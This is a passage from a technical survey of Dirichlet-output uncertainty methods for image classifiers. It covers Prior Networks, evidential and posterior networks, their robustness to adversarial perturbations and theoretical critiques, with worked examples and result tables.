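| TinyImageNet | Textures | 96.4 | 91.2 | 98.4 | 98.7 |

*AUROC in percent, averaged over three runs, from Nandy and colleagues. Outlier exposure uses entropy and the other methods use mutual information.*

The version with parameters below 1 scored highest on every test in the table. Its lead over outlier exposure is less than a point on two of the CIFAR-10 tests, but about 3 to 4 points on CIFAR-100 and 7 points on CIFAR-10 images shown to a TinyImageNet network. This is better evidence for a Dirichlet-style output than the 2018 comparisons, because the methods compared here used the same outlier data. Reverse KL fell well behind outlier exposure on both datasets with many classes.

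The TinyImageNet networks' scores near 100% may overstate how well they detect unfamiliar objects. Nandy and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR images from 32 to 64 pixels a side for this test, which may have blurred them, and the networks could have detected the blur instead.

Most of the improvement remains even when outliers' concentration parameters stay above 1. For the TinyImageNet networks, that version was within 0.3 points of the best result. Nandy and colleagues also removed each $\lambda$ in turn on CIFAR-100. Without the logit term for outliers, the AUROC on TinyImageNet was 93.6%, 0.9 points below the full loss. Without the logit term for task images, it was 91.1%, about the same as outlier exposure. Rewarding high logits on familiar images therefore seems to matter more than forcing logits below zero on outliers.

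Nandy and colleagues also estimated the size of the gap, which AUROC does not measure. They combined the maximum class probability with the differential entropy, fitted a Gaussian distribution to each group of images and computed the KL divergence between the two Gaussians. For misclassified CIFAR-100 images and TinyImageNet outliers, the divergence rose from 1.8 with reverse KL to 44.5 with the new loss. On CIFAR-10, which has fewer classes that an ambiguous image could belong to, it rose only from 1.4 to 2.1.

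Differential entropy no longer works as a score on its own, because confident predictions and outliers now both have sharp Dirichlets. Its AUROC for CIFAR-10 against TinyImageNet was 6.0%, so it nearly always ranked the outlier as the more familiar image. Mutual information and precision still ranked the images correctly.

The new loss had little effect on classification accuracy for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On TinyImageNet, accuracy fell from 62.5% to 59.4%, but it fell almost as much with outlier exposure, so training on outliers probably caused the drop. The new networks were also about as good as plain ones at detecting their own misclassifications, with an AUROC of 92.6% against 93.3% on CIFAR-10. Networks trained with reverse KL had not matched plain ones on this task.

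The lowest score among the CIFAR-10 tests, 85.3% on STL-10, may not be a defect, because nine of the ten STL-10 classes are also CIFAR-10 classes and the classifier has a correct label for most of these images. The two-class detector flagged them more reliably, with an AUROC of 93.7%. On CIFAR-100 against textures, where that detector had done poorly, the Prior Network reached 85.2%. Learning the classes as well may have helped the network reject images unlike the outliers it was trained on.

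## Dirichlet outputs trained without outlier data: evidential and posterior networks

Prior Networks learn to recognize unfamiliar inputs by training on a sample of outliers. Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Posterior Network*, call this approach hopeless because no dataset can represent everything outside the training distribution. They also point out that nothing limits the concentration parameters a Prior Network gives to inputs unlike both its task data and the outliers it was trained on.

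To show the effect, they trained reverse KL Prior Networks on MNIST digits with two different outlier sets:

| Network | Training outliers | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | KMNIST (Japanese characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Network | Uniform noise | 72.2 | 53.8 |
| Prior Network | Fashion-MNIST | 100.0 | 78.1 |
| Posterior Network | None | 97.2 | 94.6 |

*AUPR in percent, with digits as the positive class and precision as the score, from Charpentier and colleagues.*

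The Prior Network trained on clothing recognised clothing perfectly, but on Japanese characters it was 16.5 points behind a network trained without outliers. *Natural Posterior Network* (Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger failure on photographs. A CIFAR-10 Prior Network trained with house numbers as outliers had an AUPR of 99.9% on house numbers but 59.6% on faces, where Monte Carlo dropout reached 71.0% without training on outliers.

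Two families of Dirichlet methods need only the labelled task data. Evidential deep learning uses a new loss, while Posterior Networks also model where the training data lie.

### Evidence and vacuity

Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, replace the softmax with a function whose output is never negative, such as ReLU. They call the output for class $k$ the evidence $e_k$ and add 1 to get the concentration parameter:

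$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1$$

An input with no evidence for any class therefore gets the flat Dirichlet. No parameter can fall below 1, so the network cannot produce the Dirichlets concentrated at the corners of the simplex that training with forward KL produced for ambiguous inputs.

The method borrows from subjective logic, a theory of reasoning with uncertain opinions, to divide a total of one between the classes and "I do not know":

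$$b_k = \frac{e_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}, \qquad S = \sum_{k}(e_k+1)$$

Here $S$ is the precision of the Dirichlet, $b_k$ is the belief in class $k$, and $u$ is the uncertainty, which later papers call vacuity. Vacuity is 1 when there is no evidence and approaches 0 as evidence accumulates. The formula for $u$ has the same form as the uncertainty score of inhibited softmax, with the number of classes in place of the constant.

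Suppose a three-class network outputs the evidence (7, 2, 0). The Dirichlet is (8, 3, 1) and its precision is 12. The beliefs are 0.58, 0.17 and 0, which leaves a vacuity of 3/12, or 0.25. The class probabilities are the mean of the Dirichlet, (0.67, 0.25, 0.08). The evidence (3, 3, 3) also gives a vacuity of 0.25, although it is spread evenly across the classes, because vacuity depends only on the total evidence.

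### The squared-error loss and its penalty

For each training image, Sensoy and colleagues take the squared difference between the label and the class probabilities, averaged over the Dirichlet. If $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $\hat p_k = \alpha_k/S$, this average is

$$\sum_k (y_k-\hat p_k)^2 + \sum_k \frac{\hat p_k(1-\hat p_k)}{S+1}$$

The first sum measures the prediction error and the second measures the variance of the Dirichlet. With evidence (7, 2, 0) and correct class 1, the sums are 0.181 and 0.037, for a total of 0.22. Sensoy and colleagues also tried two losses based on logarithms, but these produced excessively high beliefs and less stable training.

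If class 2 is correct instead, the loss is 1.05. With no evidence at all, it would be only 0.83, so a network that cannot classify an image correctly does better to withdraw its evidence. A second term strengthens this incentive by penalising evidence for wrong classes:

$$\lambda_t\, \text{KL}\big[\text{Dir}(\tilde\alpha)\,\|\,\text{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\big], \qquad \lambda_t = \min(1,\, t/10)$$

The parameters $\tilde\alpha$ are the network's parameters with the correct class's parameter reset to 1. In the example, if class 1 is correct, $\tilde\alpha$ is (1, 3, 1) and the divergence is 0.63. If class 2 is correct, $\tilde\alpha$ is (8, 1, 1) and the divergence rises to 1.93, because most of the evidence supports a wrong class.

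The weight $\lambda_t$ grows with the training epoch $t$ and reaches its full value at epoch 10. If the penalty were at full strength from the start, it could push the outputs for misclassified images to the flat Dirichlet before the network learned to classify them.

### No direct pressure on unseen inputs

Both terms are sums over training images. The penalty trains the network to give little evidence to the wrong classes of a digit, but neither term penalises evidence on a letter or a photograph. High vacuity on such inputs must come from how the network generalises.

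Sensoy and colleagues' own explanation of how evidence arises shows why this may fail. A digit network may learn that a large circle is evidence for 0. If many sixes also contain the circle, they act as counterexamples, and training reduces this evidence. A letter O contains the same circle but never appears in training as a counterexample, so the network may well assign it strong evidence for 0.

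ReLU networks have a similar problem with inputs far from the data. If the logits along a line away from the origin are $(7\alpha, 2\alpha, -\alpha)$ and ReLU turns them into evidence, the vacuity falls from 0.25 at $\alpha = 1$ to 0.03 at $\alpha = 10$. If all the logits decrease along the line instead, the evidence falls to zero and the vacuity rises to 1, and the loss does not favour either outcome.

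In the original experiments, Sensoy and colleagues trained a small LeNet network on MNIST and tested it on typeface letters from notMNIST. They trained another on five CIFAR-10 classes (dog, frog, horse, ship and truck) and tested it on the other five. They compared the evidential network with methods including a plain network, dropout, a deep ensemble and several Bayesian networks. On both tests, the evidential network's class probabilities had entropy much closer to the maximum than those of the other methods.

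Sensoy and colleagues presented these results as cumulative plots of entropy on the unfamiliar images, without an AUROC. A network that was uncertain about everything would also do well on such a plot, so the results do not show how well entropy separated familiar from unfamiliar images. The results also do not test vacuity as a detector, because entropy was the common measure used to compare all methods.

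Keeping only predictions with lower and lower vacuity raised accuracy on familiar test images to 100%. When a digit 1 was rotated, the ordinary network classified it as a 2 with high confidence between 60 and 100 degrees, while the evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply from about 50 degrees. Evidential training had little effect on overall MNIST accuracy, which was 99.3%, compared with 99.4% for the ordinary network.

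### Training images without evidence

Evidential networks can also fail on their training data. Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025), in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, report a test accuracy of about 36% on CIFAR-100 for a network with ReLU evidence and the squared-error loss, nearly 40 points below an ordinary softmax network.

They trace the problem to images for which the network outputs no evidence. If a training image has the logits (−1, −2, −3), ReLU turns them all into zero. The loss is 0.83, but a small change to any logit leaves the evidence at zero, so the gradient is zero and the network learns nothing from the label. Other functions reduce the problem. With exponential evidence, $e_k = e^{z_k}$, the gradient shrinks with the evidence but does not reach zero.

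Pandey and colleagues demonstrated this with four MNIST images. An ordinary network soon classified all four correctly. The evidential network reduced the evidence for two of them to almost nothing and then stopped improving, so its accuracy was still 50% after 100 iterations. The penalty on misleading evidence can worsen the problem, because it pushes more images towards zero evidence and does nothing to raise their evidence again.

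Their repair adds a term for images whose correct class $t$ has a negative logit:

$$-\frac{K}{S}\, z_t$$

The factor $K/S$, the vacuity, weights the term. For the logits (−1, −2, −3), the vacuity is 1, so the term pushes the correct logit up at full strength. The term weakens as evidence accumulates and disappears once the correct logit becomes positive.

In a test with five training images for each CIFAR-100 class, the repair raised the AUROC for detecting house numbers from 63.3% to 88.2%. The detection score was one minus the maximum class probability, so the result does not show that vacuity became a better detector. Accuracy in this setting also rose, from 49% to 77% with exponential evidence, which may explain much of the AUROC gain. The new term helps the network learn from labelled images but, like the original loss, is not applied to unseen images.

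### Evidence that grows too large

The original penalty excludes the correct class, so evidence for that class can grow without limit. In the three-class example, raising that evidence from 7 to 70 lowers the squared-error loss from 0.22 to 0.006 and leaves the penalty at 0.63. In *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning*, Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026) argue that this encourages a network to inflate its features and weights, so that even noise can produce a lot of evidence.

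In a medical example from Tang and colleagues, an evidential network trained on microscope images of blood cells had an AUROC of 15.3% on abdominal CT scans, so it usually assigned less uncertainty to the scans than to the blood cells. They suggest that staining variations and complex tissue produce unusually large feature values, which the last layer turns into evidence.

Their first change extends the penalty to all classes, including the correct one. The divergence from the flat Dirichlet rises from 1.56 for the evidence (7, 2, 0) to 5.11 for (70, 2, 0). The small improvement in squared error no longer outweighs this increase unless the penalty has a very low weight. On CIFAR-10, they used a weight of 0.5.

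The second change limits evidence through the last layer. Each class has a learned prototype vector $r_k$, and the evidence depends on the angle between this vector and the image's features $h$:

$$e_k = \ln\!\left(1 + e^{\gamma(\cos(h,\, r_k) - m)}\right)$$

The scale $\gamma$ and the threshold $m$ are also learned. With $\gamma = 10$ and $m = 0.5$, features that point exactly along a prototype give its class the maximum evidence of 5.01, while features at right angles to it give 0.007. Multiplying all the features by ten does not change the evidence, because the angles stay the same.

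This layer stops evidence from growing with distance but does not make it decrease. An unfamiliar input still gets the maximum evidence if its features point in the same direction as a prototype. Training can also raise that maximum by increasing $\gamma$, so only the penalty limits it.

The method separated CIFAR-10 images from house numbers with an AUROC of 93.6%, compared with 80.4% for the original evidential method. Removing either change reduced the AUROC to about 82%, and removing both reduced it to 33.3%. Accuracy also rose, from 66.9% with neither change to 92.3% with both, so part of the improvement in detection may come from a better classifier, as in Pandey and colleagues' experiment.

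### Counting nearby training data

Posterior Networks limit evidence on unseen inputs more directly. An encoder, a neural network such as VGG-16, turns each image into a short list of features $z$. For each class, a second model estimates how densely that class's training images occupy the feature space. Charpentier and colleagues use normalizing flows, which transform a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian, through reversible steps into a more complicated one whose density is easy to calculate.

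The concentration parameter for class $c$ is

$$\alpha_c = 1 + N_c\, p(z \mid c)$$

where $N_c$ is the number of training images in the class and $p(z \mid c)$ is the density at $z$. The product is a pseudo-count, which stands for the number of class-$c$ examples observed near $z$. It takes the place of evidence in the evidential method.

With 1,000 training images in each of three classes, the outputs might look like this:

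| Position in feature space | Class densities | Dirichlet | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among images of class 1 | 0.1, 0.002, 0 | (101, 3, 1) | 0.03 |
| Where classes 1 and 2 overlap | 0.05, 0.05, 0 | (51, 51, 1) | 0.03 |
| Away from all training images | 0.0001, 0, 0 | (1.1, 1, 1) | 0.97 |

The second Dirichlet is the target of reverse KL training when an input is equally likely to belong to either of two classes. The third is almost the flat Dirichlet that Prior Networks learn from outliers, but this network needs no outliers for training.

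Outlier data become unnecessary because a probability density must integrate to one over the whole space, so the pseudo-counts for a class have a fixed total of $N_c$. Training raises the density around the training images, which leaves less for the rest of the space. An evidential network has no such constraint and can raise its evidence for all inputs at once.

Pseudo-counts are not literal counts of images, because density depends on the scale of the features. In a six-dimensional space, halving all distances makes every density 64 times higher for the same images. Charpentier and colleagues standardise the encoder's output with batch normalization, which they found made training more stable.

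They train the encoder and the flows together. The loss is the cross-entropy averaged over the Dirichlet, one of the options Sensoy and colleagues rejected, plus a small reward for spread-out Dirichlets. This loss favors high pseudo-counts for the correct class, while the budget limits how far they can rise across the feature space.

### How well pseudo-counts detect unfamiliar inputs

The largest gain was on Sensorless Drive, a dataset of 49 numerical measurements per example. Charpentier and colleagues left two of its 11 classes out of training and used them as OOD data. The Posterior Network's AUPR was 88.7%, compared with 50.6% for an ensemble and 38.1% for a reverse KL Prior Network.

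On CIFAR-10 against house numbers, a Posterior Network with a VGG-16 encoder reached 77.7%, compared with 53.6% for dropout and 49.4% for the reverse KL Prior Network. The Prior Network was at a disadvantage in both tests because its training outliers were uniform noise. It classified only 64.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, whereas Malinin and Gales's networks, trained with CIFAR-100 as the outliers, classified 92.5% correctly. The comparison shows how much unsuitable outliers can harm a Prior Network, but a well-trained one might have done much better.

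The choice of encoder also had a large effect:

| Encoder | Accuracy | AUPR, maximum class probability | AUPR, precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 78.6 | 72.2 | 57.7 |
| AlexNet | 80.8 | 73.4 | 67.1 |
| VGG-16 | 84.9 | 80.2 | 77.7 |
| ResNet | 87.9 | 79.9 | 72.3 |

*Posterior Networks on CIFAR-10 against house numbers, in percent, from Charpentier and colleagues.*

For all four encoders, the maximum class probability detected house numbers better than the precision did, even though the densities are meant to improve the precision. The densities also affect the class probabilities, which approach an even split where the pseudo-counts are low. A more accurate encoder did not always make the precision better at detecting house numbers.

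The method depends on the density model too. On Sensorless Drive, removing the flows lowered the AUPR from 88.7% to 31.2%. Fitting the flows to the features of an already trained classifier gave 71.8%. Without batch normalization, that version classified only 15.1% of examples correctly, presumably because the flows assigned almost no density to the features of many examples. Charpentier and colleagues also found that performance dropped when the feature space had too many dimensions.

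### One density for all classes

A Posterior Network needs a separate flow for each class, which becomes expensive when there are many. The Natural Posterior Network, described in the 2021 paper by Charpentier and colleagues, uses a single density to set the total evidence and an ordinary softmax to divide it:

$$\alpha_c = 1 + N_H\, p(z)\, \hat p_c$$

Here $\hat p_c$ is the softmax probability of class $c$, and $N_H$ is a fixed budget, set larger when there are more feature dimensions. The same approach works for predicting quantities and counts, with other distributions in place of the Dirichlet.

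The paper proves that evidence disappears far from the data, where Hein and colleagues showed that ordinary ReLU networks become highly confident. Like theirs, the proof follows a line out from the origin. Once the line enters its last flat-sided region, the features move ever further from the origin. If the density cannot change too abruptly, it must approach zero there, because its total is finite. The evidence therefore disappears, and the prediction returns to an even split.

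The theorem assumes that the features respond independently to the input in each region and that the density has bounded derivatives. It applies to inputs that move away without limit, so it does not cover an unfamiliar photograph whose features lie close to those of familiar ones.

The difference shows in the CIFAR-10 results. On images with pixel values far outside the normal range, the new network's AUPR was 94.9%, compared with 89.2% for an ensemble. On ordinary images of house numbers, its AUPR was 77.8%, below the ensemble's 82.5%. On images of faces, its AUPR was slightly higher than the ensemble's, at 76.9% compared with 74.2%.

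The 2021 paper acknowledges that the method detects novelty only in features that matter for the task. If a network classifies objects by shape, its features may contain no information about colour, so it would probably miss a change of colour. When the features barely distinguish dogs from cats, as in Li and colleagues' experiment, a density model would assign high evidence to many images of dogs.

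Fitting the density to raw pixels would keep the information that learned features discard, but earlier pixel-based density models sometimes failed to separate CIFAR-10 from images of house numbers. Both papers therefore fit the density to a small set of learned features, even though this makes some kinds of novelty undetectable.

### Training the density separately

Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026), in *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*, return to evidential networks and take the total evidence out of the loss. They proved that, for one version of the evidential loss, a perfectly trained network would give the same total evidence to every input. They therefore calculate the total from a density model instead:

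$$\alpha_k = 1 + n\, p(x)\, P(k \mid x)$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples, $p(x)$ is the density of the input and $P(k \mid x)$ is the classifier's probability for class $k$. (The prior parameters need not be 1, but this is the usual choice.) If all the estimates were perfect and used the same features, Bayes' rule would make these pseudo-counts identical to those of a Posterior Network.

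The practical difference is that Carlotti and colleagues train the classifier and the density model separately, so a developer can add a density model to almost any finished classifier. For MNIST, they estimated the density of the pixels. For CIFAR-10, they fitted Gaussian distributions to 640 features from a trained wide residual network, so the result still depends on what those features capture.

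Trained on CIFAR-10, the new method detected house numbers with an AUROC of 96.6% and CIFAR-100 images with 90.0%, close to a deep ensemble's 96.3% and 90.7%. In the same comparison, a Posterior Network reached only 77.6% on house numbers, but its classification accuracy was also lower (81.7% versus 95.0%), so better features may explain part of the gap.

They also removed each component in turn. When they removed the density, the AUROC fell to about 50% on both OOD sets. Removing the classifier's probabilities reduced accuracy to 10%, the level of guessing, but did not change the AUROC. The ranking of inputs by familiarity therefore came entirely from the density model, and a developer who needed only that ranking could use the density model without a Dirichlet. The Dirichlet combines the density with the class probabilities, so that predictions move towards an even split between the classes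 on unfamiliar inputs.

The method was less successful on spectra from a telescope survey. Carlotti and colleagues trained on galaxies and quasars, with stars as the OOD data. The AUROC was 67.9%, against 74.3% for an ensemble. They attribute the low scores to features that stars share with the other two classes and to a training set too small for a good density estimate.

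## Dirichlet outputs under adversarial attack

The unfamiliar inputs in the tests so far came from other datasets and weren't altered to fool the detector. An adversarial input is an input deliberately changed to mislead a network. The changes are usually too small for a person to notice, but they can make a classifier label a frog as a deer.

An attacker may want to change the label, or leave it alone and change the uncertainty score. Lowering the score on an unfamiliar image gets it past a check that should have sent it to a human reviewer. Raising the score on ordinary images gives reviewers a large number of false alarms.

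An uncertainty score could also help detect attacks that change the predicted label. Malinin and Gales (*Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, 2018) argue that natural images fill only a small part of the space of possible images, and that altering one probably moves it out of that part. A network that is uncertain everywhere outside that part would then assign the altered image high uncertainty. They concede that some altered images remain natural images near the boundary between two classes, where no classifier can avoid all errors.

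A defence that uses uncertainty to detect adversarial inputs needs testing against an attacker who knows about it. An attack aimed only at changing the label may also raise the uncertainty, but an informed attacker can search for a perturbation that changes the label and leaves the uncertainty unchanged.

### When an attack counts as a success

Malinin and Gales count an attack as successful only if it changes the prediction and evades the detector. They set the detector's threshold so that the share of successful attacks equals the share of ordinary images wrongly flagged, and call this share the joint success rate. For example, if 60 of 100 attacks change the label, and a threshold that flags 20 of 100 ordinary images misses 20 of those 60, the joint success rate is 0.2. If every attack changes the label and the altered images have the same distribution of scores as ordinary ones, the rate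 is 0.5.

### Matching the size of the logits

According to Malinin and Gales, a Prior Network is harder to attack because the attacker has to match the size of the logits as well as their differences. For example, an attacker might want an ordinary image with the logits (4, 1, 0) to be assigned to the second class. The logits (1, 4, 0) and (−3, 0, −4) both give that class a probability of 0.936 and keep the original entropy of 0.27. But the precision is 58.3 for the first and 1.07 for the second, so the mutual information rises from 0.015 to 0.17. A detector that uses entropy misses both attacks, while one that uses mutual information can catch the second.

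However, the extra requirement applies to a single number, and the attacker can adjust all 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image. Fewer altered images will work under this requirement, but experiments are needed to measure how hard they are to find.

The first experiments, on CIFAR-10, used attacks that ignored the detector. Multi-step attacks had joint success rates above 90% against a plain network and against Monte Carlo dropout. A rate above 50% means that the altered images looked more familiar than the ordinary ones. Against a Prior Network trained with CIFAR-100 as outliers, the rate still reached 80%. It peaked at 15% when the Prior Network had also trained on altered images, so most of the protection came from training on attacks.

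Malinin and Gales then gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector. Nearly every attack on the plain network produced the intended label, compared with 45% of those on the ordinary Prior Network and 40% of those on the one trained on attacks. They concluded that, with appropriate uncertainty measures, "adversarial attacks are not a great security concern", but called for tests with stronger attacks.

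### The correct class with a wide Dirichlet

In their 2019 paper, Malinin and Gales used the reverse KL loss for adversarial training. Ordinary adversarial training adds altered images to the training set with their correct labels. Their version also specifies how uncertain the network should be about these images. It keeps the two-part Prior Network loss, but altered images replace the auxiliary outliers, and their term has a weight of 30. The target strength is 1 for altered images and 100 for ordinary ones. With three classes, the target is (101, 1, 1) for an ordinary image of class 1 and (2, 1, 1) for an altered one. Both targets favour the correct class, but the mutual information is 0.008 for the ordinary image and 0.21 for the altered one. Because reverse KL averages the parameters where the two kinds of image overlap, a barely altered image gets a target between the two.

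The networks were tested with attacks meant to swap the probabilities of the two most likely classes, which changes the predicted label but not the entropy. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 30 of its 256 levels. On CIFAR-10, their joint success rate against the Prior Network was 0.25 after 1,000 steps. The rate reached the maximum of 0.5 against a plain network, an adversarially trained network, and dropout versions of both. Attacks prepared on a separately trained copy of the Prior Network failed entirely.

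A joint success rate of 0.25 is still high for practical use, because one attack in four changes the label undetected, at a threshold that also flags a quarter of ordinary images. Malinin and Gales claim only that successful attacks take much more computation. An attack that fails after 1,000 steps does not prove that no successful one exists.

The gain was smaller on CIFAR-100, perhaps partly because of the training targets. With ten classes, the target precision is 110 for ordinary images and 11 for altered ones, a tenfold difference. With 100 classes, the targets are 200 and 101, only about a twofold difference, so low precision is a much weaker sign of an attack.

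In the paper, Malinin and Gales also tried a second attack that aimed to match the whole Dirichlet, including its precision. In principle it should evade detection better, but it was harder to optimise and succeeded less often than the attack on the class probabilities. In their 2018 comparison, they had used this weaker attack on the Prior Networks and the stronger one on the plain network and dropout, which may account for some of the Prior Networks' advantage.

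The 2019 tests leave out two strong attacks that limit the total change to an image instead of the largest change to any pixel. They also lack a comparison with an ordinary softmax network trained to give uncertain predictions on altered images, so the results do not separate the benefit of the Dirichlet output from the benefit of that training.

### Attacks aimed at the uncertainty score

Sensoy and colleagues had also reported that their evidential network was clearly more robust to attacks than other methods on two datasets. In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020) tested robustness more broadly. They attacked a reverse KL Prior Network, an evidential network, a Posterior Network and a distilled network, which learns a Dirichlet that imitates an ensemble's predictions. Charpentier (2024) describes the study again in a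 doctoral dissertation, *Uncertainty Estimation for Independent and Non-Independent Data*, and counts more than 138,800 attack settings across two image datasets and two tables of measurements.

Some attacks targeted labels, and two others targeted the differential entropy directly. The first altered CIFAR-10 images to look unfamiliar to a CIFAR-10 network and left the house-number images unchanged. The second altered the house-number images to look familiar.

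| Network | No attack | CIFAR-10 altered, radius 0.2 | CIFAR-10 altered, radius 0.5 | House numbers altered, radius 0.2 | House numbers altered, radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 81.8 | 47.2 | 22.4 | 40.7 | 23.3 |
| Prior | 54.4 | 30.0 | 17.9 | 30.7 | 19.5 |
| Distilled | 82.8 | 59.2 | 28.9 | 57.2 | 20.8 |
| Evidential | 80.3 | 45.4 | 21.7 | 46.5 | 34.6 |

*AUPR in percent for separating CIFAR-10 from house numbers by differential entropy, from Kopetzki and colleagues.*

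The radius is the largest distance allowed between the original and the altered image. A distance of 0.5, spread evenly over all the pixel values, changes each by only 0.009.

The lowest scores for separating CIFAR-10 from house numbers are 15.4%, at larger radii. If CIFAR-10 was the positive class and both test sets were used in full, a completely reversed ranking would score 15.4% and guessing would score 28%. At a radius of 0.5, most of the scores in the table are below 28%, so the detectors tended to rank house numbers as more familiar than CIFAR-10 images.

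The Prior Network scored only 54.4% even without an attack, although it had trained with CIFAR-100 as outliers. Malinin and Gales's reverse KL networks separated the same two datasets with an AUROC of 98.2%, using mutual information. The table is therefore weak evidence of how a well-trained Prior Network would compare with the other three.

Attacks that targeted only the predicted label, not the uncertainty estimate, also went largely undetected. On CIFAR-10, where guessing scores 50%, the Posterior Network's AUPR for detecting altered images was 66.9% at a radius of 0.2 but 31.2% at a radius of 4. The Prior Network never exceeded 56.0%, and the evidential network was always below 50%. In one example, the network classified altered images of a frog as a deer or a bird, with precision about the same as or higher than for the original image.

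The scores also stopped separating correct predictions from wrong ones. Charpentier reports that the Posterior Network's AUPR for this task fell from 98.7% without an attack to 7.8% at a radius of 0.5. The drop exaggerates the damage to the ranking, because the figures only make sense if correct predictions are the positive class. In that case, an attack that makes most predictions wrong lowers the AUPR even if the ranking is no worse.

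On tabular data, larger adversarial changes were easier to detect. On Sensorless Drive, the Posterior Network's AUPR for detecting label attacks was 36.9% at a radius of 0.5 and 99.0% at a radius of 4. This fits the network's design, because a large enough change moves the input to a region where training data is sparse.

### Certified decisions and attempted repairs

Attacks cannot prove that a network has no weaknesses, so Kopetzki and colleagues also used randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the majority decision. If the majority is large enough, a theorem guarantees that no change to the image within a certain radius can reverse the decision. They applied this to the decision between "familiar" and "unfamiliar", choosing a threshold separately for each network.

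They also tried to repair the networks by training on noisy images:

| Network | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | House numbers, ordinary training | CIFAR-10, noise training | House numbers, noise training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 23.6 | 99.3 | 63.3 | 93.4 |
| Prior | 83.2 | 3.7 | 1.5 | 97.5 |
| Distilled | 63.7 | 27.9 | 68.6 | 86.3 |
| Evidential | 53.2 | 54.9 | 58.9 | 92.9 |

*Percentage of images with a correct and certified decision at the lowest noise level, from Kopetzki and colleagues.*

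After ordinary training, the Posterior Network's decisions were certified correct for nearly all house-number images but fewer than a quarter of CIFAR-10 images. Its decisions on another 74.9% of CIFAR-10 images were certified but wrong, so small changes to the images could not correct them. The Prior Network had the opposite imbalance, with a larger share of certified correct decisions on CIFAR-10 than on house numbers. Training with noise helped three of the networks but made the Prior Network label almost every input as unfamiliar.

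Training on label attacks made the predicted classes more robust but did not help the networks detect attacks. Neither training on label attacks nor training on uncertainty attacks consistently reduced the share of certified wrong decisions. Kopetzki and colleagues concluded in 2020 that their fixes favoured either familiar or unfamiliar images, and that making networks robust on both remained difficult.

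In the published version, Kopetzki and colleagues (2021) report a better result with median smoothing, which replaces the uncertainty score with its median over many noisy copies of the input. Median smoothing significantly increased robustness, whereas adversarial training had only a minor effect. But each copy needs its own pass through the network, so the method loses the speed advantage of single-network methods.

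### Should a network flag an attack or withstand it?

The two groups' measurements are compatible because they tested different networks and attacks. Malinin and Gales's best results come from Prior Networks trained to give altered images a wide Dirichlet. Kopetzki and colleagues also trained on attacks, but they do not describe using that target. Malinin and Gales did not test attacks that make unfamiliar images look familiar. The results agree where the tests overlap, since up to 80% of attacks got past Malinin and Gales's ordinary Prior Network in 2018. However, Kopetzki and colleagues' later study undermines Malinin and Gales's broad conclusion that year that attacks are no great concern.

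They also disagree about what a network should do with an altered image. Malinin and Gales count high uncertainty on such an image as a success. Charpentier argues that the network should keep the correct label and the original uncertainty, because a person would see no difference between the two images. By that standard, the wide Dirichlet is a weakness. An attacker can get ordinary images rejected by altering them slightly, because the network has been trained to give altered images high uncertainty.

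### Keeping the Dirichlet steady

Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, train an evidential network in a way closer to Charpentier's view. They search for small changes to an image that shift the Dirichlet as far as possible, and add a loss term that pulls the logarithms of the concentration parameters back towards their values for the original image. If no logarithm moves by more than 0.1, the precision changes by at most about 11% and each class probability by at most about 22%.

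The evaluation covered networks that may decline to answer when the entropy of their class probabilities is high. Its main measure, AUGRC, is the share of images that a network answers wrongly, averaged over all possible rejection rates, so lower is better. Each method's results were averaged over ordinary and attacked CIFAR-10 images, where the attack could change each pixel value by up to 8 levels.

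More robust classifiers did not always estimate uncertainty better. IKL-AT, a recent form of adversarial training, was more accurate than the standard form (69.9% compared with 68.1%) but had a slightly worse AUGRC (8.00 compared with 7.85). The new method improved both, with an accuracy of 71.8% and an AUGRC of 6.52, compared with 70.3% and 7.68 for the best earlier method.

The Dirichlet seems to contribute to this result. In one set of tests, replacing the evidential loss on ordinary images with cross-entropy lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 69.6% and raised the AUGRC from 6.67 to 7.88. Stabilising only the class probabilities, and not the precision, gave much worse results, with 64.6% accuracy and an AUGRC of 10.43. Controlling the precision during training therefore helped, even though the entropy score does not use it.

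Removing the stabilising term reduced accuracy to 20.1%, averaged over ordinary and attacked images. The network must therefore have misclassified most of the ordinary images too, which means training had failed altogether. Pandey and colleagues also found that adversarial training of evidential networks is sensitive to the weight of the penalty on evidence for wrong classes, and can become ineffective.

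Sournac and colleagues used strong attacks aimed at the label. They did not test attacks that target the entropy score directly or disguise an unfamiliar image as a familiar one.

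## Proofs that the predicted spread does not measure lack of knowledge

An attacker can manipulate a Dirichlet network's uncertainty score, but several theoretical papers argue that the spread of the Dirichlet does not measure a lack of knowledge even when nobody tampers with the input.

### Uncertainty that should shrink with data

Suppose we estimate how often a coin lands heads by Bayesian updating from a flat Dirichlet prior. After five heads in ten tosses, the posterior is Dirichlet(6, 6), and the probability of heads has a standard deviation of 0.14. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the posterior is Dirichlet(501, 501), and the standard deviation is 0.016. The lack of knowledge about the coin has shrunk, but the data uncertainty is the same because the next toss is just as hard to predict.

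Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) set two requirements for any loss that trains a network to predict a second-order distribution (a distribution over class probabilities). First, as the training set grows, the expected uncertainty must never rise and must fall at some point. Second, with unlimited data, the prediction must narrow to a single point at the true class probabilities. Both requirements apply only to inputs like those in the training data, so uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs may stay high however large the training set is.

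The proofs use the coin, which stands for a single input that the learner observes repeatedly. This is easier than the case of a real network, which usually sees each input once, with one label, and has to estimate the class probabilities from similar inputs.

### What labels can teach

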